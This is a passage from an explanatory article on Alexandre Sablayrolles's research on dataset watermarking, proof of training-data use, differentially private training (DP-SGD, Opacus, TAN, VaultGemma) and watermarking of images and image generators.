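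Marking 1% of the data changed the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch by at most 0.1 percentage points, no more than the usual difference between two training runs. When only the final layer was retrained, marking lowered accuracy by up to half a point with 1% of the data marked and by about one point with 10%.

The test on the weights needs white-box access. If only the model's loss is available, the owner can check whether it is lower on marked images than on the unmarked originals. This test is much less sensitive, and worked only when at least 20% of the training data was marked. If the full list of class probabilities is available, the owner can get a more sensitive test by training a copy to reproduce them and testing the copy's weights. This method gave a p-value below 10⁻³ with 2% of the data marked, but it takes a very large number of queries.

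Sablayrolles and his co-authors called the work a proof of concept. They assumed that whoever trains the model does nothing to counter the marks, and thought a statistical analysis of the features would probably reveal the secret directions. They hoped later work would deal with opponents who know how the method works. The method also can't help owners whose unmarked images are already public.

### Proof by planted marks

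Lawsuits over the training data of language models have since made this a legal question too. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that ordinary membership inference can't settle it. To convince a judge, a data owner must show that the attack would rarely flag a model that wasn't trained on their data. That requires knowing how the model would have behaved without the data, and nobody outside the company can retrain it to find out.

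The usual substitutes don't work well. If the owner compares an article with others published after the model was trained, the model's output may differ only because the newer articles mention newer events. Comparing a published text with unpublished drafts also fails, because the model may have learned about the published version from other texts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list. A model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than the rejected names, because it was trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about the character.

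Randomly chosen marks avoid the problem. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article and later ranks all possible numbers by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the article, the real number is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top 1%. This holds however the model was trained, because the newspaper chose the number at random. The cosine test in *Radioactive data* works for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarked training text as sound evidence, along with long passages that the model reproduces word for word.

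*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) addressed the weakness of the black-box test. The dataset's owner creates secret keys, which are images of random noise, each with a randomly chosen label. The owner then subtly alters a few real images so that training on them pushes a model towards giving the keys their secret labels. To test a model, the owner shows it the keys and counts how often the secret label is among its ten best guesses. With 1,000 classes, this would happen 1% of the time by chance.

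With 0.1% of ImageNet altered, models trained in the same way as the owner's ranked the right label in their top ten for 87.5% of the keys, and the combined p-value over four models was about 10⁻⁶⁰. When the owner used a ResNet-18 and the suspect used a transformer with different data augmentation, the share of keys fell to 10% or less and the p-value was about 0.02 at best. Bouaziz and colleagues found that standard tools for spotting tampered data failed to detect their marks, but they did not test mixing the marked dataset with others.

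The idea has also spread to text. Some developers can watermark their language models' output. They use a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then make the model slightly more likely to produce green ones. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. In one example that Zhang and colleagues cite, a passage had 28 green tokens where about 9 would be normal. The probability of this happening by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

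Tom Sander, Pierre Fernandez, Douze and others showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that this preference passes to other models that train on the text. They could tell with high confidence whether someone had fine-tuned a model on watermarked output. Detecting fine-tuning on output without a watermark was difficult in the most realistic cases. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), Sander, Fernandez and others applied the method to benchmark contamination, which *Déjà Vu* had studied with ImageNet's validation set. They used a watermarked language model to rephrase test questions before release, and could later detect when a model had trained on the questions if the training had noticeably raised its score.

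## Private training and image watermarking at Meta

Sablayrolles spent most of his remaining time at Meta on differential privacy, the defence that had stopped Watson and colleagues' attack.

It limits how much any one example can change the outcome of a computation. Here the computation is training, which involves random choices, so the same data can lead to many different models. Let M(D) be the model that comes out of training on a dataset D. The training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models,

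P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Epsilon (ε), the privacy budget, limits how much more likely any outcome can become when one example is added to the data. The limit is an increase of about 11% at ε = 0.1, a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1, and a factor of nearly 3,000 at ε = 8, a common choice in research. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed the limit, and researchers often set it near one divided by the number of training examples. The guarantee covers every possible attack on the finished model, including those not yet invented.

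DP-SGD, the standard way to train a network privately, works with gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how the loss on that example would change if the parameter changed. Ordinary training averages the gradients over a batch of examples and adjusts the parameters accordingly. One step of DP-SGD goes as follows:

1. Pick each of the N training examples with probability q = B/N, which gives a batch of about B examples.
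2. Compute a separate gradient for each example.
3. Clip the gradients, which means shrinking any that are longer than a fixed length C to exactly that length.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum, and divide by B.
5. Adjust the parameters using the result.

Clipping prevents any example from shifting the sum by more than C, and the noise hides a shift of that size. Each step still adds some privacy loss, so a program called an accountant calculates the total, ε, over the training run.

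### Opacus

The second step is awkward in practice because PyTorch, the software in which many researchers build their networks, normally returns only the average gradient of a batch. The simplest workaround is to process one example at a time, but graphics processors are fast only when they handle many examples at once. In August 2020, Facebook released Opacus, a library to solve this problem (*Introducing Opacus*, 2020). *Opacus* (Yousefpour, Shilov and colleagues, 2021) describes how the library computes all the separate gradients of a batch together. Sablayrolles is one of four authors marked as equal contributors to the paper.

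With Opacus, a user can make an existing training program private by changing as few as two lines. Opacus rejects networks that can't be trained this way, such as those with batch normalisation, which mixes information between examples so that no example has a separate gradient to clip.

The table shows how many seconds one pass over CIFAR-10 took with a small image network.

| Software | Batch of 16 | Batch of 2,048 |
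|---|---|---|
| PyTorch without privacy | 11.07 | 0.79 |
| Opacus | 32.02 | 1.89 |
| DP-SGD written in JAX | 10.20 | 2.60 |
| BackPACK | 46.57 | 10.02 |
| Custom TensorFlow Privacy | 41.51 | 30.73 |
| PyVacy (one example at a time) | 198.35 | 192.76 |

At the larger batch size, Opacus was about 100 times faster than PyVacy, and privacy made training 2.4 times slower. Opacus did much worse with an LSTM, an older type of network for text, taking about 29 times as long as PyTorch without privacy and seven times as long as the TensorFlow version.

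Opacus's bigger weakness was memory use. If a network has L parameters, a batch has b examples, and each example's data takes up A units of memory, ordinary training needs about bA + 2L units. Opacus needs about bA + (1 + b)L, because it stores a gradient for each example instead of one for the whole batch. For large layers, this can multiply memory use by about b/2. Yousefpour and colleagues measured increases of up to 334 times for embedding layers, but only 1.5 times for attention layers.

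Later versions reduced the problem. According to PyPI, the Python package site, Opacus gained "ghost clipping" in August 2024. This method finds the length of each gradient without storing the gradient, but needs a second pass through the network. PyTorch's *Enabling Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP2) in Opacus* describes combining it with splitting the model across processors. This allowed Llama 3 with eight billion parameters to be fine-tuned on eight graphics processors (with the embedding layers frozen), where the older setup ran out of memory even with one example per processor. The current release, 1.6.0, is newer than version 1.5.4, which piwheels' *opacus* page dates to May 2025, so development continued well after Sablayrolles had moved to Mistral.

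### TAN: tuning private training cheaply

Even with good software, training a large network privately took too much computation to allow much trial and error. Reproducing the best private result on ImageNet took four days on 32 A100 graphics processors, and finding good settings takes many runs. In *TAN Without a Burn* (2022), Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles showed how to do most of this search with a small fraction of the computation. The paper appeared at ICML in 2023, with Sablayrolles as last author.

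DP-SGD requires so much computation mainly because it needs very large batches. It adds noise once per step to the sum of the gradients, so the noise in the average has a standard deviation of σC/B, where B is the batch size. In a small batch, the noise obscures what the examples have in common. Lowering σ would help the network learn but weaken the privacy.

To describe this trade-off, the authors combined the settings into one quantity. For S training steps,

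η² = q²S / (2σ²), and ε ≈ η² + 2η√ln(1/δ).

The total amount of noise, or TAN, is 1/η. For ImageNet with a batch size of 16,384, σ = 2.5 and 72,000 steps, the formula gives ε = 8.26, while full privacy accounting gives 8.00.

The approximation holds only when σ is above about 2. Below that, ε rises steeply, which the paper calls a "privacy wall". Doubling both the batch size and σ leaves the noise in the average gradient unchanged, so the network should train much as before, but ε can fall sharply if σ moves past the wall. This is why earlier researchers repeatedly found that huge batches worked best. Once σ reaches about 2 to 4, increasing both further takes more computation and gains almost no privacy.

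The same rule works in reverse for tuning. If a planned run has a batch size B of 32,768 and σ = 2.56, dividing both by 128 gives a batch size of 256 and σ = 0.02. The ratio σ/B stays at about 0.000078, so each step has the same amount of noise in its average gradient. With the same number of steps, the small run needs 1/128 of the computation and shows roughly how well the settings would work at full size.

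The small run is not private, and only the final, full-size run has the privacy guarantee. One example can shift the sum of gradients by up to C. In the full run, C is 0.39 standard deviations of the noise, so the shift is hard to notice. In the small run, it is 50 standard deviations, so anyone who saw the update could tell that the example was there. The small run draws each example less often, but that does not make up for the exposure.

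As the batch grew, accuracy stayed almost constant on CIFAR-10 but fell slowly on ImageNet, along a line regular enough to extrapolate. The researchers suspect that the natural randomness of small batches helps training. The best settings, however, were the same for every batch size they searched, from 128 to 1,024.

Sander and colleagues searched for the best settings using batches of 128 instead of 16,384. This cut the compute 128-fold, so a search could run on a single A100 in under a day. One full run with the best settings reached 36.1% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8. They then used small runs to test doubling the batch size and using a quarter of the steps, which leaves η unchanged. A full run with a batch of 32,768 and 18,000 steps reached 39.2%.

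The best earlier result at this budget, by Soham De and colleagues, was 32.4% as published and 30.2% when Sander and his co-authors reproduced it. The reported gain of nine points is over the reproduced figure, and the gain over the published one is about seven. Both are large improvements, but the result is still far below the 83.1% that DeiT reached without private training. Transformers like DeiT performed worst of the designs Sander's team trained privately, probably because they need many steps to learn basic properties of images.

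More training data improved both privacy and accuracy. On CIFAR-10, going from 25,000 to 50,000 training images lowered ε from 13.7 to 7.1 and raised accuracy from 71.1% to 74.0%, with the batch size, noise and number of steps unchanged.

One weakness is that the reported ε leaves out the search for settings, even though choosing them by looking at private data also reveals something about the data. The paper follows the usual practice of ignoring this, and suggests tuning on a similar public dataset where one exists. The small runs are also ruled out if nobody may train a non-private model on the sensitive data.

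### Private language models since TAN

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues at Google (2025) similarly separated training from privacy accounting. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels, always with a batch size of 1,024. They assumed that learning depends on the noise-batch ratio, which is TAN's σ/B, and calculated afterwards how much privacy larger batches would give. Their recommended settings needed 5 to 100 times less computation than baseline settings for similar results. They also found that the best model size is usually at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it.

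These results guided the training of VaultGemma, an open model with one billion parameters. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report ε ≤ 2 after 100,000 steps with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction. TAN's short formula fails for this run because the noise level, σ = 0.61, is far below the threshold of 2. With 13 trillion tokens of training data, the formula would give an ε of about 0.14. By TAN's reasoning, a batch about three times as large, with noise increased in proportion, would have brought the true ε close to that figure but taken three times the computation.

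Private training made VaultGemma much less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for the similar-sized Gemma 3 and 6.0% for GPT-2, a model from 2019. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factual accuracy on AI topics of 43.2% for VaultGemma, 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 27.7% for GPT-2.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one example. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence, so text that appears in many sequences has weaker protection. Google's team prompted the model with the starts of about a million training passages and found no memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi chose passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly,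 compared with 10.9% for the non-private Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. Repeated text falls outside the guarantee, so this result doesn't break it. Sinha and McKenna (2025) had already explained in a blog post that the model can reproduce a fact that appears in many sequences.

### Proven bounds and measured leakage

A privacy guarantee limits how much a model can leak, but the actual leakage may be much smaller. Two of Sablayrolles's papers examine this gap. In *CANIFE*, Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock (2022) measured leakage in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and send in updates instead of their data. They designed an artificial example, called a canary, whose update is nearly perpendicular to the other devices' updates, then tested how reliably an attacker could detect it in the noisy total. On a collection of celebrity photographs, a model with a proven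 ε of 50 had a measured ε of about 6. A stronger attack might find more leakage, so the measurement can't replace the proof. In *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy*, Stock, Shilov and colleagues (2022) proved a tighter bound for a harder attack, in which the attacker must recover a secret without already knowing it. They planted a fake 16-digit card number in GPT-2's fine-tuning data. Without private training, the model gave the number a probability of 67% after the right prompt. With even the weakest noise they tested, the attack could not fully reconstruct the number.

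The bound in the reconstruction paper depends on how hard the secret is to guess. A secret of b bits takes about 2^b guesses, so 16 random digits amount to about 53 bits. The number of bits that leak is at most

L(b) = min over α > 1 of [(α − 1)d_α / (α ln 2) + b/α],

where d_α bounds the Rényi divergence of order α, one of a family of measures of how far a single example can shift the distribution of trained models. L(b) grows more slowly than b, so a long secret leaks a smaller share of its bits. Training with little noise may therefore fail to hide whether a known sentence was in the data, yet still protect a random card number inside it. Stock and colleagues found the bound very close to the actual leakage in a simple language model, and GPT-2 leaked less than the bound allowed.

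Sablayrolles also studied the limits of membership inference with Saeed Mahloujifar, Graham Cormode and Somesh Jha in *Optimal membership inference bounds for adaptive composition of sampled Gaussian mechanisms* (2022). *CANIFE* cites that paper for the point that large privacy budgets often give no useful protection against such attacks.

### Watermarking an image through its embedding

While working on privacy, Sablayrolles also returned to the technique behind *Radioactive data*, changing an image's pixels to move its embedding in a secret direction. This time the aim was to recognise the image itself after someone had copied and edited it. In *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces*, Fernandez, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) hid the mark using an existing network that had not been trained for watermarking.

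The network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without labels using DINO. This method trains a network to give similar outputs for different versions of the same image, such as cropped, blurred or recoloured copies. An image's embedding therefore changes little when someone edits the image, which makes the embedding a good place for a watermark.

The owner draws a random secret direction a, a vector of length one with 2,048 numbers. An image counts as marked if its embedding x satisfies

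|x · a| > ‖x‖ cos θ,

which means that x lies within an angle θ of the line through a, inside a cone that opens in both directions. The width of the cone sets the false alarm rate. For one false alarm in a million, cos θ is about 0.11 and θ about 84 degrees. So wide a cone can be so selective because nearly all directions in 2,048 dimensions are almost perpendicular to any given one. As a check, the authors tested all 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet, none of them marked, and got one false alarm.

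To mark an image, a program adjusts its pixels in 100 small steps. At each step, it applies a random edit (a rotation, crop, blur or resize, or none), computes the embedding of the result and works out which pixel changes would push the embedding further into the cone. It favours textured areas, where changes are harder to see, and limits the total distortion. At the usual setting, pixels change by an average of about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255.

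A longer message needs several perpendicular secret directions, one for each bit. A bit is 1 if the embedding points towards its direction and 0 if it points away. The marking program pushes the embedding to the correct side of each direction, with some margin for later edits. Thirty directions are enough for about a billion messages.

The table shows results for 1,000 varied photographs. The second column is for the simple mark at a false alarm rate of one in a million. The other two columns are for 30-bit messages, where guessing would get 50% of the bits wrong.

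| Edit | Marks detected | Wrong bits | Messages with any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Rotation by 25 degrees | 97% | 3.3% | 43.4% |
| Crop to half the area | 95% | 4.8% | 58.3% |
| Crop to a tenth of the area | 39% | 28.9% | 100% |
| Blur | 99% | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 81% | 20.8% | 98.9% |
| Phone screenshot | 76% | 23.9% | 100% |

The simple mark is quite robust, but a 30-bit message rarely survives compression or a screenshot intact. Error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to repair mistakes, would help with the milder edits. Switching to a ResNet-50 trained on labels cut detection from 81% to 20% after JPEG compression and from 39% to 6% after the severe crop.

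Networks built for watermarking still had advantages. On 128 by 128 pixel images cropped to a tenth of their area, HiDDeN, a well-known system of this kind, made no bit errors, while the new method got 45% of the bits wrong. With JPEG compression, the new method did slightly better, getting 16% of the bits wrong against HiDDeN's 23%. The new method is also slower, because it needs 100 rounds for each image, while a specialised network needs only one pass.

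### From marking images to marking generators

*The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, March 2023) introduced Meta's best-known watermark for AI-generated images. Sablayrolles is not one of its five authors, but four of them (Pierre Fernandez, Teddy Furon, Jégou and Douze) also worked on the earlier paper. The fifth is Guillaume Couairon.

Their method changes the generator, which avoids the slow process of marking each finished image. A latent diffusion model first creates a compressed version of an image, and a decoder then turns it into pixels. Fernandez and colleagues briefly retrained the decoder so that every image it produces contains the same hidden string of bits, which a separate network can read. They could identify a generated image cropped to a tenth of its area more than 90% of the time, with under one false alarm in a million. Sablayrolles helped develop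 an earlier method in the same group, but his published work on images does not include marking generators.

Fernandez's doctoral thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), has a chapter on each of the two methods. Since then, some researchers have turned from marks that survive editing to marks that are hard to fake. Someone who copies a company's watermark onto another picture could get the company blamed for an image its generator never made. *CSGuard* (2026), which cites *The Stable Signature*, aims to prevent such forgery in diffusion models.
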